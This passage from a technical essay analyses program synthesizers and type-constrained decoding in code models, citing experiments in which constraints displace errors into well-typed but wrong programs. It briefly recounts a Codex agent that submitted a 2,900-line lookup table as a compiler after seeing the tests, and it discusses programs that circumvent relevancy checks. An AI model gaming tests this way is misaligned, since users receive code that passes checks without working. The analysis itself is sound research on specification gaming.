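Polikarpova and colleagues' synthesizer, Synquid, takes refinement types as its goals, and these can constrain every input at once. For example, `replicate` should return *n* copies of a value *x*, so its goal type is a list of length *n*. The first candidate the search considers is a degenerate one, the empty list. This would be a complete solution if the goal were an ordinary list type, but it doesn't meet the length condition for every *n*.

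But the empty list has length 0, so Synquid works out the weakest condition under which it would be correct, which is *n* ≤ 0. It keeps the empty list for that case and tries a recursive call for *n* > 0. To guarantee that the function eventually stops, the call has to use a smaller number than *n*, so the search discards *n* and *n* + 1. It then finds the solution, which puts *x* in front of `replicate (n − 1) x`. The empty list, which would have ignored the user's inputs if it were the whole program, is now the base case of a correct function. The whole search takes a fraction of a second.

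Polikarpova and colleagues evaluated Synquid on 64 problems. It produced five sorting algorithms and operations on several kinds of balanced search tree, and it proved each program correct with respect to its type. The conditions also speed up the search, because Synquid can reject a fragment before building the rest of the program. Synquid took less than two seconds to synthesize a program for inserting an element into a search tree, but more than two minutes when the researchers turned off one form of this early rejection.

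However, the proof shows only that the program meets its type, and Synquid's sorting type allows a function to drop duplicates. When the researchers gave Synquid a general function for processing a list from right to left, it inferred that the missing helper had to take an ordered list and a new element and return an ordered list whose set of elements includes the new one. A helper that discards a number already in the list also meets this requirement, so the helper's type has the same gap as the sorting type. The user gets either that helper or one that keeps duplicates, depending on which the search reaches first.

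Closing such gaps takes ingenuity. For list reversal, Polikarpova and colleagues wrote a type that requires that, for any relation, if it holds between each earlier and later element of the input, it must hold between each later and earlier element of the output. The type also requires the two lists to have the same length, because an empty output contains no pairs and would otherwise qualify. Only reversal meets both conditions, but few programmers would think of them on the spot. In the slides for her talk *Generating Programs from Types*, Polikarpova describes a trade-off in which simple types are easier for programmers and expressive types are less ambiguous.

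### Requiring a program to use its inputs

Guo and colleagues chose the simpler side of that trade-off. Their synthesizer, H+, takes only an ordinary Haskell type as its query and searches a library of 291 functions. It treats each function as a step that uses up values of its input types and produces a value of its output type, and looks for the shortest sequence of steps from the query's inputs to its result.

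To keep the number of types manageable, H+ starts by treating them all as the same. For the `firstJust` query, with a library of only `fromMaybe`, `catMaybes` and `listToMaybe`, it first proposes `fromMaybe def mbs`. The type checker rejects this because `mbs` is a list, so H+ adds a distinction between lists and other types. Its next proposal, `fromMaybe def (listToMaybe mbs)`, fails because the value has an extra layer of `Maybe`. After one more distinction, H+ finds the intended program. With the full library, that program came eighteenth because there were many more ways to satisfy the same query.

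H+ requires a program to use every input at least once, a rule that Guo and colleagues borrowed from SyPet, an earlier synthesizer for Java. H+ would have done worse without it. Programmers seldom list an input they don't need, so the rule is a reasonable guess about what they want. It excludes both `def` and `head (catMaybes mbs)`.

The search then produced programs like `fst (def, mbs)`, which puts both inputs in a pair and takes the first, and `const def mbs`, which calls a library function that ignores its second argument. Both just return `def`. Guo and colleagues describe them as "ingenious ways to circumvent the relevancy requirement". To catch such programs, they ran an analysis from the Haskell compiler that looks inside the library functions and determines whether a program needs each input.

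This is displacement in the sense used so far, because blocking `def` moves its longer equivalents up the list. It also fits the introduction's two-part definition of specification gaming, because nobody intended these programs and they pass the check. But H+ has no reward and doesn't learn between queries. It tries programs in order of size, so when the shortest program that ignores an input is blocked, the next shortest appears.

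For each of 44 queries, Guo and colleagues collected up to five programs and judged whether a programmer might find them useful.

| Version of H+ | Programs returned | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| both filters | 179 | 66 (37%) |
| without the compiler's analysis | 189 | 65 (34%) |
| without the rule that every input must appear | 199 | 26 (13%) |

So the rule nearly tripled the share of useful results, a gain much larger than the displacement into disguised programs. Even with both filters, 63% of the programs were not useful. H+ found a well-typed program for 43 of the 44 queries, but only 32 queries had a useful one among the first five. The standard for "useful" was also generous, and the researchers applied it by hand because most queries had no known right answer. Two of the first five programs for the `firstJust` type met it, although the intended program was thirteen places further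 down.

In some of the remaining failures, the program uses all its inputs, but for the wrong purpose. Guo and colleagues wanted a function that looks up a key in a list of key-value pairs. When they gave the keys a generic type that supports only equality tests, H+ returned the intended program first. When they made the keys integers, H+ produced many irrelevant programs, including one that treated the key as a position in the list and returned the value stored there. A generic type rules this out because a key of unknown type can't serve as a position.

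### Running the candidates

*Digging for Fold* (James, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents Hoogle+, a search tool that adds tests to the engine of H+. Users can supply a type, some input-output tests, or both. The paper's running example is `dedup`, which removes adjacent duplicates, so `[1,1,2,2,1]` becomes `[1,2,1]`.

Hoogle+ runs each candidate on many small inputs, even when the user supplies no tests. It discards a candidate that crashes or fails to finish on every input, such as one that takes the first element of an empty list. It also discards a candidate that behaves the same as an earlier one on every input. On the 45 benchmark queries, these checks often removed more programs than they kept, sometimes ten times as many.

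Hoogle+'s checks remove broken and repeated programs, but a wrong program may be neither. `init (head (group xs))` takes the first run of equal elements and drops one of them, which turns `[1,1,2,2,1]` into `[1]`. James and colleagues use it as an example of a candidate that Hoogle+ keeps while removing a second program with the same behaviour. A constant function can also survive. For example, `drop (length xs) xs` uses its input twice but always returns the empty list.

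The checks can also discard programs they should keep. For a query about flattening nested lists, Hoogle+ treated two different programs as duplicates because none of the inputs it tried was nested deeply enough to distinguish them.

A user's tests express some of the intention that the type leaves out, but a wrong program can easily pass them by accident. James and colleagues introduce `dedup` with the test that "abaa" should become "aba". The library function `init`, which drops the last element of a list, also passes that test.

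In a study with 30 Haskell programmers, participants solved 44 of 60 tasks with Hoogle+, compared with 29 of 60 using an ordinary library search engine and an interpreter. Everyone used the ordinary tools first, so practice may account for part of the difference. Only one of the 73 solutions was wrong. A beginner using Hoogle+ accepted a program for `firstJust` that crashed on inputs the beginner never tried.

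That is much better than H+, where 37% of the programs were useful, mostly because of the people using the tool. They had read a description of the task, they could inspect the candidates, and 93 of their 115 searches included at least one test. Type-only searches were the least popular, even though many Haskell programmers regularly search libraries by type.

### What a language model has that these searches lack

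Unlike a synthesizer that tries programs in order of size, a language model has seen a lot of code that people wrote for a purpose, and it usually has a description of the task, or at least a function name such as `firstJust`. A sampler that picked each name at random from the two inputs and the 291 functions in H+'s library would write `def` about seven billion times as often as the five-name program we wanted. A competent language model would probably write the five-name program more often. If so, filtering its drafts by type would leave few degenerate programs, because it wrote few to begin with.

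Some systems fall in between. Guo and colleagues mention InSynth, which guides a type-directed search with weights based on how often programmers use each library function. In *TyFLow*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a language model to choose which typing rules to apply.

The synthesizers therefore show which wrong programs a type permits, but provide very little evidence of how often a model would write them. They are probably a better guide when the model is largely unable to do the task, since it is then less likely to favor a real solution over an empty list. They also miss long wrong programs that a model can write. A search that starts with the smallest programs would never reach the 2,900-line lookup table that the Codex agent submitted as a compiler. The agent could write it because it had access to the tests and had learned what lookup tables are used for.

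## Decoding experiments: how blocking type errors works and what replaces them

When a constraint stops a language model from making a type error, the model has to write something else. It might write the intended program, because unlike a synthesizer it is given a description of the task. It might also write code that type-checks but doesn't do what was intended. Experiments by several groups let us estimate how often each happens.

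### Rejecting one token at a time

Constrained decoding adds a check to the loop in which a model writes code:

1. The model reads the prompt and the program so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software draws a token according to those probabilities.
3. The constrainer checks whether the program so far, with this token added, is the beginning of at least one valid program.
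4. If it is, the software adds the token and goes back to step 1. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and goes back to step 2.

The token that ends the text gets a stricter check, because the program must already be valid. The loop gives the same probabilities as masking every invalid token in advance, but it is much faster because the constrainer checks only the tokens that are drawn. In one test with a small model, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

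The decoding loop can't get stuck, because the vocabulary includes all the common single characters. If the program so far has a valid completion, at least one next token keeps it that way. So every program the model finishes is valid. But the guarantee doesn't cover unfinished programs, and a model can keep adding acceptable tokens until it runs out of time.

An ordinary compiler can't do step 3, because it expects a complete program. It would reject `return xs.so`, although that is how `return xs.sort()` begins.

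### Checking types in unfinished code

The first systems for constraining generated code used grammars. A context-free grammar, the usual kind, can ensure that every bracket closes, but it can't keep track of whether `num` was declared as a number ten lines earlier.

In *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context*, Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues (2023) took a first step beyond grammars. When a model writing Java typed a dot after an object, their software looked up the object's fields and methods, as a code editor does for autocompletion, and blocked all other names. The share of programs that compiled rose by 13% to 25% in relative terms. Agreement with the original developers' code, measured from the start of the completion to the first difference, rose by only 3% to 7%. Their main measures didn't include tests, so we don't know how many of the additional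 programs worked.

Two years later, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended the constraint from names after a dot to whole programs in a large subset of TypeScript. Their running example is a function that checks whether a piece of text represents an integer. The model has written this much:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
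  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` expects text, but `num` is a number. Here are five ways to continue.

| Continuation | Problem | Grammar | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | leaves a bracket open | reject | reject |
| `ber` | makes `number`, which is not a variable | accept | reject |
| `()` | calls a number as if it were a function | accept | reject |
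| `, 10)` | gives `parseInt` a number | accept | reject |
| `.toString()` | none | accept | accept |

CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` when unconstrained, and the program didn't compile. With the type constraint, it wrote `.toString()` instead and completed the function correctly.

The constrainer is a prefix automaton, a machine that reads the program character by character and keeps a set of states. Each state records which piece of syntax is unfinished, which variables exist and their types, and which type must come next. In the example, the state after `num` records that the program is inside the first argument of `parseInt` and has a number where text is required. Mündler and colleagues built the automaton so that every state it can reach can lead to a finished program, so the software can test a new token just by checking whether any states remain after the automaton reads it.

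A separate search determines which states to keep. It searches a graph in which each node is a type and each directed edge is an operation that leads from one type to another. From "number", the member `.toString` leads to "function that takes nothing and returns text", and calling that function leads to "text". Because this path reaches text, the automaton allows `.toString`. If no path led from a number to text, the automaton would drop the state.

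The search could follow some routes forever. For example, every TypeScript value has a `valueOf` method, so the search could continue to functions that return functions, and so on. Mündler and colleagues prevent the search from exploring types more complex than the starting type and the goal, unless those types lead to a basic type it hasn't reached yet. With this limit, the constrainer is sound but incomplete, because it may block a well-typed program that takes an unusual route. The constrainer also requires some type annotations that TypeScript leaves optional.

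The search only establishes that a route exists, and the model has to choose which one to take. `num.toFixed()` also produces text, for example, but rounds the number first. The model also has to choose what to return when a function might end without returning anything. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a correct loop to find the largest divisor of a number, but put nothing after it. The constrainer forced it to add a statement, and the model added `return 1`. Any other number would have passed the type check too. The constrainer can guarantee that a function has a valid ending only because the model can always write a constant of the right type.

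### Fewer compilation errors and slightly more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. They used TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. Each model attempted 159 HumanEval problems four times and 384 MBPP problems once, which makes 1,020 programs. The models wrote functions from descriptions (synthesis), translated functions from Python, and used the compiler's error messages to repair programs that didn't compile.

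On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. In synthesis, even a perfect grammar constraint would have removed only 9% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP, while the type constraint removed 75% and 56%.

Functional correctness rose much less. The average relative increase in pass@1 was 3.5% in synthesis, 5.0% in translation and 37% in repair. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 56.6% to 58.3% in synthesis on HumanEval.

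Most of the remaining compilation errors came from programs the models never finished. In one HumanEval problem, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `.sort` on a number. The constrainer blocked this, so the model wrote `.toString()` and then kept adding text operations to the expression until it ran out of time or tokens.

### What replaced the type errors

Mündler and colleagues' tool doesn't support every feature of TypeScript, so they imitated one that does. They kept each unconstrained program that compiled and had the model write the others again under the constraint. The whole gain in correctness must therefore come from programs that originally failed to compile.

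For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the type constraint reduced the number of HumanEval synthesis programs that failed to compile from 103 to 44. Pass@1 rose from 29.1% to 30.2% of 636 programs, or from 185 to 192, so only 7 of the 59 newly compiling programs were correct. On MBPP, 8 of 40 were. Across both benchmarks, 15 of the 99 newly compiling programs were correct, and the other 84 type-checked but failed their tests.

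Mündler and colleagues report this count for two of the models, 17 correct out of 26 for Gemma 2 27B and 15 out of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B. The table, calculated here from their published results, extends the count to all six models in synthesis and matches both of their numbers. The last column shows how often the programs that compiled without help were correct.

| Model | Newly compiling | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Share correct if compiled unaided |
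|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99 | 15 | 84 | 15% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 19 | 33 | 37% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26 | 17 | 9 | 65% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 34 | 21 | 13 | 62% | 72% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 97 | 28 | 69 | 29% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21 | 15 | 6 | 71% | 81% |
| All six | 329 | 115 | 214 | 35% | 64% |

About a third of the type errors that the constraint removed became correct programs, and about two-thirds became well-typed but wrong programs. The number of well-typed but wrong programs rose from 2,005 to 2,219, while total failures, including programs that don't compile, fell from 2,545 to 2,430. The 214 additional wrong programs were already failures before the constraint, but they were counted as compile errors.

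The share of correct programs rises with size among the three Gemma models, from 15% to 37% to 65%. This makes sense if the constraint only enforces types and the model has to supply everything else. A model too weak to solve the problem can still produce code that passes the type checker.

Another, simpler reason for the small gain in pass@1 is that only 540 of the 6,120 synthesis programs failed to compile without the constraint. The constraint got 329 of them to compile. Even if all 329 had been correct, the overall pass rate would have risen by only 5.4 percentage points, compared with the actual rise of 1.9.

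Repair has nearly the same conversion rate, despite its larger relative gain of 37%. The constraint got 669 more programs to compile, and 244 of those, or 36%, were correct. The relative gain is larger because every repair problem starts from a program that doesn't compile, so there are more errors to remove and fewer correct answers to begin with. For example, Gemma 2 2B went from 11.6% to 20.9% on the HumanEval repairs, a relative gain of 79%.

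### Harder problems or a harmful constraint?

For every model, the newly compiling programs were correct less often than the ones that compiled unaided (12% versus 35% for Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval). As a result, the share of well-typed programs that were correct fell slightly across the six models, from 64.1% to 62.4%. This kind of decline is the warning sign described in the introduction.

Distortion may explain this pattern, with the constraint pushing a model into code it would seldom have written. But the same pattern would also appear if models made more type errors on harder problems. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for each of two problems. On the easy problem, 90 are correct and 10 are well-typed but wrong. On the hard problem, 10 are correct, 40 are well-typed but wrong, and 50 are ill-typed. Across both problems, 100 of the 150 well-typed programs are correct, or 67%.

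Suppose exact filtering replaces the 50 ill-typed programs. Within each problem, this doesn't change the odds that a well-typed program is correct. On average, 10 of the replacements are correct and 40 are wrong, so 110 of the 200 well-typed programs across both problems are now correct, or 55%. The ratio is much worse, even though the constraint did no harm, because the hard problem now contributes as many well-typed programs as the easy one.

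Without the results for each problem, we can't tell how much of the decline comes from each cause. We would want a third condition in which the model rewrites its ill-typed programs, with no constraint on decoding, until one compiles. That would also control for the second attempt that the constrained condition, unlike the unconstrained baseline, gives a model when its first program doesn't compile.

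Neither explanation involves specification gaming, because masking doesn't select programs by a score. The wrong programs also fail the tests, so they aren't exploiting the tests. A few of the 214 might look like evasions, such as by returning a constant to satisfy the checker, but a model that can't solve a problem and has to end the function somehow would write the same thing.

### Training a model on typing rules

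A constraint can remove wrong options, but it can't fill gaps in what a model has learned. Huang and colleagues give the example of a Java function that should return the first odd number in a list. CodeT5, a small code model from 2021, generated code that returned a nonexistent variable. Under a type constraint, it returned something else that had the right type but was still wrong. The correct expression, `l.get(i)`, has type `Integer`, which Java automatically converts to the `int` that the function must return. Huang and colleagues suspect that CodeT5 gave this expression a low probability because it hadn't learned about the conversion.

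The TyFlow system trains a model to write a program by choosing which typing rule to apply at each step. The completed series of choices contains both the program and a proof that it is well-typed. Its developers tested it on Java and on SuFu, a small functional language with little public code for a model to learn from.

| Language and base model | Candidates that fail to compile | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
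| Java, CodeT5 (220 million parameters) | 38.5% → 3.5% | 10.45% → 11.94% |
| Java, T5Gemma2 (2 billion) | 15.2% → 3.1% | 17.9% → 23.2% |
| SuFu, CodeT5 | 83.1% → 0% | 24.1% → 37.9% |
| SuFu, T5Gemma2 | 61.2% → 0% | 29.3% → 43.1% |

Correctness rose in all four cases, but by very different amounts. With CodeT5 on Java, 35 percentage points fewer candidates failed to compile, and the model solved about one more problem. (Each test set has only about 60 problems, so small differences mean little.)

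Huang and colleagues also tried discarding CodeT5's ill-typed programs and drawing new ones. On SuFu, this raised pass@1 from 24.1% to 31.0%. On Java, pass@1 didn't change, so every program that replaced a compilation error at the top of the list was also wrong. This filtering isn't quite equivalent to constrained decoding, though Huang and colleagues treat it that way, because filtering doesn't distort the proportions among valid programs. Distortion therefore can't explain why correctness didn't improve on Java.

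TyFlow's developers argue that it does better because the model learns to reason about types. In their own breakdown of the SuFu results, however, blocking errors accounts for more of the improvement. With all checks turned off, the model trained on typing decisions solved 24.1% of the problems, the same as ordinary CodeT5. Adding syntax checks raised this to 27.6%, and adding type checks raised it to 37.9%. Training may still have helped the model choose better when a check blocked its first choice, since ordinary CodeT5 with filtering reached only 31.0%, but that difference is about four problems.

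### Code that is legal and useless

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can enforce other rules besides typing rules during decoding. It computes a compact description of all the syntax trees that the unfinished program could still become, removes those that break the chosen rule, and blocks the latest token if none remain.

One experiment constrained decoding with typing rules on 72 MBPP problems that a model can solve without arrays or text. Three models attempted each problem at five levels of randomness, for 360 runs per model. The number of programs that compiled rose from 214 to 274 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, from 308 to 339 for CodeLlama 7B, and from 259 to 319 for CodeLlama 13B. The tool by Mündler and colleagues did better, with 337, 351 and 347 respectively, mainly because it supports more of TypeScript. The experiment counted a program as correct if it compiled, so these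 figures don't show whether any of the additional programs did what the problem asked.

In a second, more revealing experiment, the models had to rewrite a mathematical expression in a small functional language without changing its meaning. In this language, a name followed by another name is a function call. When Nagy and colleagues enforced only the grammar, CodeLlama 7B produced text beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", which the grammar accepts as a series of function calls. Chat models often introduce their code with a sentence like this, so the model was probably not trying to evade anything.

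They then required the output to be equivalent to the original expression under a set of algebraic rules. When the prompt asked for code between delimiters, the number of successes in 50 runs rose from 0 to 45 for DeepSeek-Coder, from 13 to 41 for CodeLlama 7B, and from 13 to 38 for CodeLlama 13B. Equivalence is a much stronger condition than a type and covers most of what the user wanted, but a copy of the original expression would still count as a success.

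Nagy and colleagues also describe mistakes that the constrainer can't detect until it is too late for the model to fix them. In one program, CodeLlama 7B declared a variable as constant and later tried to decrease it in a loop. A type constraint would allow the declaration, which is valid on its own, but block the decrease, and by then the model can't go back and change the declaration. Nagy and colleagues say models usually don't recover. At best, the models fill the rest of the program with legal but useless text such as comments, and at worst they write deeply nested arithmetic until the time runs out.

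### Letting the model go back

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by showing the model compiler errors while it is still writing Rust. The software repeatedly fills the gaps in the unfinished program with placeholders that fit any type, then runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the model sees the error message and tries again. This is a repair loop that begins before the program is complete, not constrained decoding. It doesn't need access to token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models.

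One of their examples shows why going back matters. Rust doesn't let a program change data if a variable that refers to part of it is used later. A model wrote a function in which `tag` refers to the start of a message. The next line deletes that part of the message, and the line after that uses `tag`. A token mask could only block the use of `tag`, which would force the model into an unnatural continuation. The sensible fix is two lines earlier, where `tag` should be a copy.

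Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small command-line programs using library functions that had recently changed. The table gives averages over the seven models and both tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the published results for each model.

| Method | Fails to compile | Passes tests | Passes tests if it compiles |
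|---|---|---|---|
| No compiler feedback | 65.9% | 26.4% | 77% |
| Feedback on finished code | 20.7% | 59.5% | 75% |
| Feedback during writing as well | 13.1% | 63.0% | 73% |

Ordinary feedback on finished code more than doubled the number of programs that passed their tests. The share of all programs that compiled but failed their tests also rose, from about 8% to 20%, and to 24% with feedback during writing. This displacement is larger than in the TypeScript experiment. But the share of compiling programs that passed hardly changed, so the many additional programs that compiled passed almost as often as those that had compiled without help.

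Earlier feedback had a smaller benefit. It reduced compilation failures by a further 7.6 percentage points and raised the pass rate by 3.5 points, a little under half as much. It gave the best pass rate in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and task. Kimi K2.7 improved the most in translation, where its compilation failures fell from 38.6% to 11.0% and its pass rate rose from 39.9% to 53.9%. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, did worse on the command-line programs. Its pass rate fell from 48.3% to 41.7%, though the drop was not statistically significant, and its compilation failures did not change. All of Claude Opus 4.8's command-line programs compiled, but 13% of them failed the tests.

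A repair loop does put some pressure on the code, and Rust has an easy way to satisfy the compiler. `panic!()` stops the program and type-checks wherever the code needs a value, which is why Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues build their placeholders from it. A model could remove a type error by replacing the difficult expression with `panic!()`. If models had done this often, many more of the compiling programs should have failed their tests. The pass rate among compiling programs fell by only about five points from the first row of the table to the last. Some evasion of this kind could explain the drop, but it could equally come from harder problems.

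## Decoding experiments: when the constraint makes programs worse

In the 2025 TypeScript experiment, six models wrote correct programs slightly more often with a type constraint. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same constrainer on the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, and found that the models wrote correct programs less often with the constraint on.

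### Three sets of programs

Biagiola and colleagues explain this with three sets of programs. The first contains the programs a model writes with more than some small probability. The second contains every program the target language allows, which here means those the TypeScript compiler accepts. The third contains every program the constrainer allows.

A sound constrainer allows only programs in the target language, and a complete one allows all of them. A constrainer that works token by token can rarely be both for a language with a complex type system. For example, TypeScript lets a function call another function that is defined later in the file. When the model writes the call, the constrainer can't check whether the definition will ever appear, and it can't undo the call later. So it rejects all such calls. It also doesn't support imports, type inference, or user-defined types.

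Rejecting valid programs does harm only when the model is likely to write them, because it then has to write something to which it gives a lower probability. Biagiola and colleagues call this incompleteness bias. A constrainer for Java 8, for example, rejects the newer features of Java, but this does no harm with a model that has only learned Java 8.

Without any constraint, Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, wrote 4,231 programs for HumanEval that compiled. The constrainer rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

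### Constraining every program

Each model attempted the 159 HumanEval problems ten times at each of three temperatures (settings that control how random the model's choices are), both with and without the constraint. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, the worst and best models, also attempted 390 MBPP problems. In total, the models wrote about 104,000 programs, each with a limit of 300 seconds and 1,000 tokens.

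The models did better without the constraint in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of them.

The table shows HumanEval results at the lowest temperature, as percentages of all programs. Each cell gives the figure without the constraint, then the figure with it. The last two columns come from subtracting the published rates.

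| Model | Correct | Compiles but wrong | Doesn't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 → 32.0 | 56.1 → 58.7 | 8.2 → 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 → 50.5 | 34.2 → 42.2 | 7.4 → 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 67.6 | 27.9 → 27.0 | 1.7 → 5.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 → 68.0 | 23.5 → 27.6 | 1.7 → 4.4 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 → 46.5 | 42.3 → 48.4 | 7.4 → 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 → 72.3 | 15.8 → 18.6 | 1.9 → 9.1 |
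| Average | 62.0 → 56.2 | 33.3 → 37.1 | 4.7 → 6.8 |

On average, the share of correct programs fell by 5.8 percentage points. About two-thirds of that share went to programs that compiled but failed their tests, and the rest to programs that didn't compile, usually because they were unfinished.

Some of the programs in the middle column are unfinished too. DeepSeek Coder hit a limit on 6.0% of its constrained programs, but only 4.4% failed to compile, so at least 1.6% stopped at a point where the code happened to compile. So the rise in finished programs that are well-typed but wrong is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

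To check their explanation, Biagiola and colleagues calculated each program's probability from the model's own token probabilities. At the lowest temperature, constrained programs were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22% of problems, and more probable on only 2%. For Gemma 2 2B, the programs that hit a limit were especially improbable. On problems that it solved both with and without the constraint, the probabilities were almost the same. We would expect this pattern if the constrainer leaves some programs unchanged and, on others, forces the model far from what it would otherwise write.

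### A call to a function that doesn't exist yet

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that counts the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards, like 121) from 1 to *n*. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote a loop that calls a helper, `isPalindrome`, and defined the helper underneath. This is ordinary TypeScript, and it compiles.

With the constraint, the model got as far as `is`. No function called `isPalindrome` existed yet, so the constrainer blocked the rest of the name. The model had to pick an existing function that starts with those two letters, and it wrote `isNaN`. In simplified form:

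```ts
if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) evenCount++;  // without the constraint
if (isNaN(i) && i % 2 === 0) evenCount++;         // with the constraint
```

The whole program type-checks, but the second line never counts anything, because `isNaN` checks whether a value is "not a number" and returns false for every whole number. If the line for odd palindromes has the same fault, the function returns `[0, 0]` for every *n*. The model also started a helper called `isN`, apparently to hold the palindrome logic, but never called it.

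The model had no score to raise, so this is displacement without optimization, though someone who saw only the finished program might suspect specification gaming. The program has the right signature and an unused helper that looks like real work, but its answer ignores the input. The constrainer made the program worse by blocking a call that wasn't an error.

In other attempts at this problem, the forced `isNaN` made the model repeat the same text until it hit a limit.

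### Why the two TypeScript experiments disagree

In the 2025 experiment, the models rewrote only the programs that had failed to compile, so the pass rate couldn't fall. A program like the palindrome counter compiled on the first attempt, so the constrainer was never applied to it. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program, so the constrainer could break programs that would otherwise have been correct.

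With the constraint, Qwen2.5 32B's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 79.6% to 81.8% in the 2025 experiment, but fell from 81.5% to 74.7% at the highest temperature in the 2026 experiment.

The two results are compatible because the first estimates what a constrainer might achieve if it never rejected a valid program, while the second measures the existing tool when it is always on. With today's tool, it makes sense to let the model write freely, run the ordinary compiler, and turn on the constraint only for programs that fail.

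### One forbidden space

Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format with lines such as `name = "Ada"`, to test a constrainer that is actually complete. They gave three models 100 tasks, each asking for a document with particular fields and contents, and counted how many documents exactly matched a reference. Each model attempted every task ten times, with a limit of 60 seconds and 512 tokens. Then they made the constrainer incomplete by forbidding one feature at a time.

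| Constrainer | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| forbids comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| forbids dotted keys (a shorthand for nested fields) | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| forbids all optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| forbids the space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

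With the complete grammar, the weakest model, Gemma 2 2B, produced valid documents 87% of the time, up from 59%. The share of valid documents that matched the reference barely changed, from 53% to 55%, so in this case blocking syntax errors didn't make valid documents more likely to be wrong. The strongest model rarely made syntax errors, so it had little to gain.

Without the grammar, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 102 invalid documents out of 1,000, and 66 of those defined the same key twice, an error a grammar doesn't detect. With the grammar, 6.6% of its documents were still invalid.

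The last row is the strangest. The constrainer still allowed `name= "Ada"`, which means exactly the same thing as `name = "Ada"`. But the strongest model's exact matches fell by 97% in relative terms, from 62.5% to 1.9%. Nearly all of this loss came from documents that the model never finished, because it hit a limit on 97% of them. About two-thirds of the few valid documents matched the reference, much as before. So the ban mostly kept the model from finishing. (The limit was tight for this model, which ran out of time on 8% of documents even with no constraint.)

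With all optional spaces forbidden, Qwen2.5 32B still wrote valid documents 91% of the time, but exact matches fell from 41.3% to 29.2%. Average similarity to the reference hardly changed, so the new differences were probably small.

The space matters so much because `name = "Ada"` appears far more often in models' training data than `name= "Ada"`, and many models treat the space and the equals sign as a single token. Without that token, they have to choose among others that they would almost never write there. Forbidding comments or dotted keys did no damage, presumably because the models seldom use them in these documents. The harm depends on how heavily the model relies on the forbidden feature, which a designer can't judge from the grammar alone.

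*Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026) suggests reducing variability, for example through the design of the language or the training data. If there were only one way to space an assignment, a constrainer would have no common alternative to reject by mistake.

### Why masking differs from filtering

Even a complete constrainer can make programs worse, because masking still distorts the mix of programs, as it did with the five-digit strings in the introduction. A two-step example shows what this could mean for code.

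Suppose a model writes a program as an opening followed by an ending. It writes opening A with probability 0.6 and opening B with probability 0.4. After A, 90% of the endings it would write are ill-typed, and the other 10% are well-typed but wrong. After B, 90% are well-typed and correct, and 10% are ill-typed.

| Outcome | No constraint | Filtering finished programs | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
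| correct | 36% | 86% | 40% |
| well-typed but wrong | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| ill-typed | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Filtering keeps the 36-to-6 ratio. Masking allows both openings, because each has at least one valid ending, so the model still starts with A 60% of the time. Masking then forces it to write the ending that is well-typed but wrong.

Multiplying each opening's probability by the model's chance of finishing it validly would restore that ratio, giving 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this chance the expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero, which is why *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes masking as "greedy and myopic".

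In this example, masking still raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 40%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer that the constraint allows. At each step, masking removes some tokens and divides the probabilities of the rest by their total. That total is at most 1, so the probability of any allowed answer can't fall. If a task has many correct programs and the constraint allows them all, their combined probability can't fall either.

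Masking with a complete constrainer could have lowered Qwen2.5 32B's TypeScript result from 82.3% to 72.3% only through practical problems such as crashes or slow checking. The rest of the drop must come from correct programs that the constrainer rejected.

But the proof doesn't limit how much the wrong programs gain. In the example, they went from 6% to 60%. A constraint can therefore raise the pass rate and still give a much worse mix of well-typed programs than filtering would.

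### Sampling without the distortion

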